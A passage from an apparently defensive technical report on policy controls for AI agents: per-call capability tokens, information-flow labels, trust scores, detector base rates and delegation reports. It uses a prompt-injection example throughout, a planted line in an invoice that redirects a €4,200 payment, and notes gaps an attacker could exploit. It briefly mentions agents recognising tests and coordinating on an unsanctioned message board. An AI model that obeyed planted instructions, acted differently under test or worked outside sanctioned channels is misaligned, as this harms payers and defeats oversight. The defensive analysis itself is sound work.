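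Real agents also work within limits that the proof leaves out. An agent without outside memory has a finite number of possible contexts, so some procedure could in principle answer the question. An agent that can write files can store more than its context holds, but a limit of 50 steps and a maximum length for each result make the possibilities finite again. Checking every case is still impossible in practice because there are too many, not because the question is undecidable.

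The owner of the computer doesn't need a prediction to protect the root directory, either. A gate in front of the file system can check each request against the permissions when it arrives and refuse any that would delete the directory, whether or not the simulated program halts. Shi and colleagues define safety by the actions an agent generates, but the owner cares about the actions that take effect. Their point about harmless-looking preparations doesn't defeat the gate, which can allow a command that lists files and still stop a later one that deletes them.

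The gate is much less useful when a permitted action is wrong in the circumstances. If the permissions allow the agent to pay any account, the gate will not block a payment to the one ending in 907. Limiting payments to accounts on file would help, but only until someone persuades the company to add that account. Shi and colleagues are right that fixed permissions don't adjust to changes in an agent's context. Their example of reading email is enough to show this without the halting problem.

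### The case that agents are easier to observe

The comparison so far makes devices and people look more transparent than they are. If malware enters a laptop through a browser flaw an hour after it starts and stays in memory, the boot hashes, patch level and disk encryption do not change, so a clean posture record does not show that a running laptop is free of intruders. Attestation researchers have long recognised this problem. Kil and colleagues argued that practical attestation has to cover properties that change while a machine runs, and Haldar and colleagues wanted it to cover more than the identity of the code (both cited by Li and colleagues).

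User posture omits even more, such as what the personnel officer read that morning or plans to do with the records. A forged letter about new bank details can deceive a clerk as well as an agent, without changing the clerk's role, second factor or location. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly proposes treating AI models like insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

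In some respects, the agent is easier to examine than the clerk. Its context is a file of a few hundred kilobytes, which the harness can save at every step. If the harness holds a payment request overnight, the context will be the same in the morning, whereas a clerk may have talked to colleagues or forgotten the details. The company can also start copies of the agent from a saved state. For example, if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it could use these copies to investigate why the agent chose the account ending in 907.

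1. The company restores the context from just before the payment request, along with the weights, settings and stored memory of that moment.
2. It has the model generate the next action 300 times, with the payment tool disconnected so that no money moves.
3. It removes the planted line from the context, and any text the model wrote under its influence, and runs the model another 300 times.
4. It compares how often the two sets of runs request a payment to that account.

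If 180 of 300 runs with the planted line make the choice in question and none of 300 runs without it do, the company has strong evidence that the line caused the choice. The serving software can process the shared context once and reuse the key-value cache for every run in a set, so most of the remaining computation goes to generating the short outputs. The company can't run this test on a human clerk, because nobody can restore a clerk's earlier state of mind and remove the effect of one letter.

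The same procedure estimates risk in advance, at least for one saved context. If none of 300 copies requests a payment to the wrong account, the company can be 95% confident that the chance of such a request at that step is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This counts against the conclusion by Shi and colleagues that risk can't be quantified beforehand, though it doesn't refute their proof, which is about certainty for all agents and inputs.

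Only someone who holds the agent's state can use these methods, so the bank has nothing to rerun. With a hosted model, the company may have no readable copy of the reasoning, and the provider may have changed the configuration behind the model's name since the payment. Reruns also become less reliable over several steps, because a copy that acts differently from the original needs a tool result that nobody recorded. If the company invents one, the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

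Agents can also be copied, which makes their sign-in records less revealing than a person's. If a user signs in from Paris and then from Tokyo ten minutes later, someone has probably stolen the password. But fifty copies of an agent can legitimately work at the same time under one identity, each with a different context. If one copy reads the altered invoice, the sign-in record for the shared identity hardly changes. Mynavi News notes that once a company has thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, its security staff will struggle to review every alert.

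### Which differences remain

Companies already give access to laptops with far more memory than any agent's context window, programs whose behaviour no general method can predict, and employees whose intentions nobody can read. Agents therefore present no new kind of problem in the size of their state, the difficulty of predicting their behaviour, or the difficulty of reading their intentions.

An agent's state changes faster than that of a device or a user, but the operator can have the harness pause the agent before each action for as long as a check takes. It would be hard to impose such pauses on a person at a keyboard. How the state is divided among parties depends on who runs each component. If the company runs its own model, it holds almost all of its payment agent's state, but the bank still has to rely on what the company chooses to send.

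Even with every part of the state and unlimited time, the bank would still lack approved values. A recorded patch level is itself the fact that the policy system needs. A complete copy of the agent's state would show that the agent had read the line about new bank details, and reruns could show how likely the agent was to act on it, but someone would still have to ask the supplier whether it had really changed banks.

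## How can a policy system decide when part of the state is hidden?

The bank has to answer a payment request within seconds, usually without seeing the agent's context, reasoning or activations. It can judge the request without considering the agent's condition, or ask where the account number came from. It can also combine its available evidence into a score, or rely on other parties to report when an agent's condition worsens.

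### Permissions checked at every call

An agent often holds one credential for a whole session, so a planted instruction can exploit everything the credential allows. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces this standing access with permissions for individual calls. A tool call from the model counts only as a request, which a policy engine outside the model checks against written rules. If the rules allow the call, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token before forwarding the call. The design follows older capability systems, which addressed the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access.

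AgentCap issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- The system has not sandboxed the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the purpose that the model declares for the call.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
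- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to outsiders.

In the published banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance, and the declared purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment. The model declares this purpose itself, so an agent that has read the altered invoice can still declare "pay bill". The declaration only prevents the agent from reusing a token for a different purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good intent.

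The trust score is based on the agent's record of calls, not the contents of its context. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused or anomalous call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. With these settings, the agent loses write access after two anomalies in a row and goes into a sandbox after three. Payments need a score of at least 0.8. A single refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56, which blocks payments until the agent has made 79 normal calls. An agent that requested a payment before checking the balance would therefore temporarily lose its main function over a harmless mistake.

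In a controlled test, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work, while ordinary session access let all three through. A baseline with only limits on duration and number of calls was a poor substitute, admitting eight calls before its budget ran out. Each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so checking every call adds little delay. The policies can still contain mistakes. A program that analyses them before deployment found a rule in a customer-service policy that made it impossible to delete a customer, because deletion required a permission that another rule forbade combining with deletion.

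Before a high-stakes action, the system in He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) compiles a "justification proof", which is a structured record, not a mathematical proof. It lists the proposed change, the relevant facts, the applicable policies, the risk and the most access that approval could grant. Several independent evaluators, which can include people, examine this record. If they approve, the system issues a temporary identity limited to that action. The record leaves out the agent's reasoning because He and Yu assume that the agent may be hallucinating or under an attacker's influence. For a payment, one evaluator might check the spending rules and another the supplier data. If all the evaluators rely on the same supplier data, an error in it will mislead all of them.

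Narrow permissions don't stop a wrong action that falls within them. An agent allowed to make one payment can still send €4,200 to the account ending in 907 unless something checks the recipient.

### Labels on what the agent has read

AgentCap's check on protected arguments uses ideas from information-flow control, a technique that labels data and limits what the labelled data can affect. The label records where a piece of text came from. The harness can usually determine the source, but it can't reliably detect whether the text is malicious.

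Two systems from 2025 apply labels to agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, which uses two models. One writes a program from the user's request without seeing the documents, while the other reads the documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks the policy before every tool call. FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data for integrity (whether an outsider could have influenced them) and confidentiality (who may receive them). It can keep an untrusted result in a variable outside the main model's context, so that reading one document doesn't make every later decision untrusted.

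With labels on individual values, the invoice payment would go as follows.

1. The operator's instructions and the day's task enter the context as trusted text.
2. The agent opens the PDF. The harness labels everything in it untrusted, including the planted line, the amount of €4,200 and the account ending in 907. An honest invoice would get the same label.
3. The agent looks up the supplier. The account ending in 118 comes from the company's own records, which the policy designates as trusted.
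4. If the model requests a payment to the account ending in 907, the policy engine refuses, because only the PDF supports that number. If it requests a payment to the account ending in 118, the engine allows it, even though the model has read the planted line.

A cruder rule would label the whole context untrusted at step 2 and forbid all payments from then on. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read.

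Even when each value has its own label, deciding which values to protect is difficult. The published AgentCap policy for payments protects only the recipient, but the amount also comes from the PDF, so an altered invoice for €42,000 would pass this check. If the company protected the amount too, the engine would refuse legitimate payments unless a trusted record, such as a purchase order, contained the same figure.

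The supplier's identity raises a similar problem. Suppose a dishonest supplier already in the company's records plants a line in another supplier's invoice, telling the agent to look up the dishonest supplier's account and pay it. The lookup returns a real account number from a trusted record, so AgentCap's check, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, would apparently allow the payment. CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps before the agent opens the invoice, so the planted line can't add a lookup. But if the program takes the supplier's name from the invoice, the invoice still determines which account the lookup returns. Strict tracking would then label that account untrusted, and to pay anyone, the company would need a purchase order or a task that names the supplier.

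Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two published sets of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, and the researchers added 51 harmless cases. Each pair of figures in the table compares the same agent without AgentCap and with it.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Net loss on harmless tasks |
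|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 3 of 51 |

AgentCap stopped most attacks, with a moderate reduction in completed work. These results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the labels contributed. They also come from one run per condition, and the small sets of harmless tasks make the size of the reduction uncertain.

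The policies had gaps despite the two zeros. On each test, both models worked under the same policy, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Some of those attacks used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from an unlabelled field. GPT-5.4 ran with the same gaps, so its zeros depended partly on how the model behaved. Other successful attacks changed only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The attacks came from published collections, whereas an attacker who knew the policy could target its gaps.

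Stricter rules can reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. Progent, an earlier system, has the agent's own model write a policy for each task, and often restricts arguments to values the model anticipated. With GPT-4o, it completed 68% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap. Under attack, the figures were 60% and 75%. AgentCap also let fewer attacks succeed, so Progent's stricter limits didn't improve security in this comparison. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the comparison themselves, using policies they had written from the tool descriptions and user tasks. A company would have to write its own policies for tasks it can't list in advance.

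Labels also have to carry over into summaries and memory notes, which can drop the source of a fact. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across memory, retrieval and summaries to future work, along with delegation between independently run agents and servers. The bank's case involves such delegation. The bank could verify the signature on an AgentCap token, but it would have to rely on the company's decision about which sources count as trusted.

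### Trust scores

A label gives the policy system a yes or no. Shi and colleagues propose a number instead, the safety margin ratio (SMR), which compares trust in the agent with the risk of the action:

SMR = (*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*_P

*T*_B is trust in the agent's belief. It is the product of three scores between 0 and 1, for the source of the agent's information, the model's confidence, and whether repeated reasoning leads to the same conclusion. *T*_I is trust in the agent's intention, the product of one score for the tool it plans to use and another for the safety of what the tool will return. *R*_P is the risk of the action, the highest of three scores for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread.

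The system allows the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold and refuses it if the ratio is below a lower one. Between the two, it asks the user to confirm.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5. Before the agent opens the PDF, trust in its belief is 0.9, trust in its intention is 0.8, and a supplier lookup has a risk of 0.3. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.4, which is above both thresholds, so the system allows the lookup. After the agent reads the PDF, trust in its belief falls to 0.4, and a payment has a risk of 0.6. The ratio is now 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.53, which is below both thresholds, so the system refuses the payment.

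These inputs are all invented, and nothing yet calibrates them. Calibration would link each ratio to a known rate of harm, for example by showing that one in 500 payments with a ratio of 1.2 goes to the wrong account. Without it, a small disagreement between assessors can change the decision. If another assessor rated belief after the PDF at 0.8, the ratio would be 1.07 and the system would ask for confirmation instead of refusing.

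The scores may also not reflect the attack. An agent that has accepted the false account number can be confident about it and reach the same conclusion every time, so only the source score would fall, and that score falls for any supplier's PDF, altered or not. The calculation then works much like an untrusted label, but it loses detail by averaging the whole context into one number. A provider could add a probe's reading of the activations, which might distinguish the two invoices, but that reading would need calibration too. Shi and colleagues list confidence estimates that attackers can't fake as an open research problem.

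They illustrate the ratio with two cases, using values set by hand. One reconstructs an incident from December 2025, in which an agent on the Doubao AI Phone reportedly got users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen by tapping the screen faster than a person could. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, below the case's threshold of 1.2. But with a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust gives only 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, so the system would have blocked the agent at any tapping speed.

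In the other case, hidden text in an advertisement orders a bank transfer. The ratio is 0.027 and the threshold is 1.5, but with a risk of 1.0 the ratio can never exceed 1, so it could never reach the threshold. A plain rule against unconfirmed transfers would have had the same effect without trust scores. Under Shi and colleagues' own rule, the system should refuse at such a low ratio, yet in their example it asks the user whether to proceed. The cases show how the formula works but don't test whether it can tell a safe transfer from an unsafe one.

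### Alarms when attacks are rare

A detector gives the policy system something it can measure, because researchers can count its hits and false alarms. These rates are easy to misread when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of corrupted calls and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean ones, and one call in 1,000 is corrupted. In 100,000 calls, the results would be:

| Calls | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
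|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 2,093 alarms, and 95 of them (about 4.5%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. This is the base-rate problem. When the event is rare, even a small error rate on ordinary cases produces more false alarms than correct ones.

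A policy system can still use such a detector if it compares the expected loss with the cost of checking. After an alarm, a €4,200 payment has a 4.5% chance of being corrupted, so the expected loss is about €190, and a phone call to the supplier that costs €10 in staff time is worth making. Without an alarm, the expected loss is about 20 cents, and the call isn't worth making. A supplier lookup could go ahead even after an alarm, since a wrong lookup does little damage by itself.

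This calculation does what the safety margin ratio is meant to do, but in units that the bank can check against its records. However, it depends heavily on the base rate. If only one call in 100,000 were corrupted, the expected loss after an alarm would be about €2, and the phone call would cost more than it saved. Attackers can also change the base rate at any time, and they can test their text against a detector before sending it.

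If every alarm in the example went to a person for approval, someone would have to review 1,998 harmless calls to find 95 corrupted ones. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. It compares this to an attack in which someone sends a user sign-in prompts until the user accepts one. A manager who has approved 20 harmless payments in a row may not look closely at the account number in the next one.

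### Reports of a change in state

Another organisation, or another agent in the same task, may report a problem that the policy system can't see. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) sets out rules for using such reports when agents delegate work to one another. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which delegates a smaller part to C. If someone compromises A, C still has a valid credential, and a policy system that checks only C will keep approving C's requests.

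Agent-ZTA distinguishes the authority that C received, *D*, from the authority it may use now, *E*. For every request, the policy system computes

*E* = *D* ∩ *M* ∩ *K*

where ∩ keeps only the operations that appear in every set. *M* contains the operations that the current restrictions on this branch of the work allow, and *K* contains those that the policy allows given the reported condition of C and the relevant agents above it. Since *E* can never contain anything outside *D*, no report can give C more authority than it originally received.

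In Khan and Syed's example, C may read and write a resource. The policy makes A's condition relevant to writing but not to reading.

| Report | Can C read? | Can C write? |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Yes | Yes |
| A is degraded | Yes | No |
| A's record is missing or out of date | Yes | No |
| C has read untrusted input, so the branch is in containment | Only if the containment policy allows it | No |
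| An agent outside this chain is degraded | Yes | Yes |

Agent-ZTA refuses an operation if it lacks a record that the policy requires, whereas many systems would treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Reports also travel upwards, so if C reads a malicious document, the policy system reassesses what B and A may do on that branch while their other work continues. In the payment example, the company could use a separate agent to open PDFs. After a report about the altered invoice, the policy system would suspend the payment that depended on it without affecting payments for other invoices.

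Khan and Syed give definitions and worked cases but no experiments. Their system needs someone else to detect the problem, and it can't cancel an action that has started or undo one that has finished. If five agents are relevant to a payment and each has a 2% chance of an independent false report, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The system also refuses requests when records are missing, so if each of the five records is available 99% of the time, it refuses about 5% of requests for that reason alone.

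The reports trace recorded delegations, so they miss work that agents pass on in other ways. In the Hugging Face incident, agents assigned tasks to each other on an unsanctioned message board. A policy system that used only recorded delegations would not have connected those agents.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals framework is an existing standard for sending similar reports about user sessions between organisations. A service subscribes to reports from another party, such as its customer's identity provider. When an administrator ends a user's session or a laptop stops meeting the customer's security rules, the provider sends the service a signed message. The service can then close the connection without waiting for the user's credential to expire.

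These messages could also reduce the delay between checks for agents. If the company revoked its payment agent's session after finding the altered invoice, it could notify the bank immediately. But the standard events describe changes to sessions, credentials and devices. To report that an agent had read a suspicious document, the company and the bank would have to agree on an additional event and how the bank should respond.

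They would also have to decide which documents should trigger a message. If every untrusted document did, almost all the messages would be about legitimate invoices. Limiting messages to suspicious documents would expose the bank to the detector's false alarms and misses. The bank would also depend on the company to send the messages, and the company might not notice an attack or might prefer not to mention it.

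The OpenID Foundation has started to consider the security of agents more generally. In March, the threat-modelling subgroup of its community group on AI identity management submitted the *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

### What NIST has asked for

NIST's work on agent identity in 2026 began with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards can identify agents, control their access and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

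The paper is mostly about identity and authority, but parts of it cover what this report calls state. One of its five areas of interest is tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, so that policy decisions can take their source into account. This is similar to the labels in CaMeL, FIDES and AgentCap. Booth and colleagues also ask whether access rules can change when an agent's context changes. Their example is an agent that gains new tools and combines data from several sources, which might reveal information to its user that no single source would.

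Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how it could log both actions and intent so that any tampering would be detectable. They list SPIFFE among the relevant standards, and one implementation of it supports attestation of the software requesting an identity, which could provide evidence about the harness. They don't ask for evidence of the model's serving configuration, reasoning or activations.

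These are questions for public comment, not requirements. The first stage also covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It could help the company manage its payment agent, but it does not cover what the bank should require when another organisation's agent sends a request.

NIST's August post draws on the comments and addresses familiar weaknesses in how organisations handle credentials. NIST advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials for narrow tasks. It notes that agents can pursue a goal in unexpected ways, such as using a credential that someone has left exposed, so it advises limiting what the agent can reach, with a hardened harness or a sandbox for agents on users' own machines. In the post,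 NIST does not ask for evidence of what an agent has read before each decision.

The project has since moved towards a practical demonstration. In September, the centre outlined an effort to identify and authorise agents that help develop and deploy software, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of a security company. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". The page offers a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones.

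NIST separately asked for information on securing agents. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests in the replies included a policy layer with fixed rules, narrowly scoped credentials, and human oversight that increases with risk. All of these can work without knowledge of the agent's internal state. Respondents also asked for monitoring while agents run, with the ability to reverse their actions, which would require at least some evidence of what an agent is doing. For example, a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but only if someone notices the mistake before the recipient moves the money.
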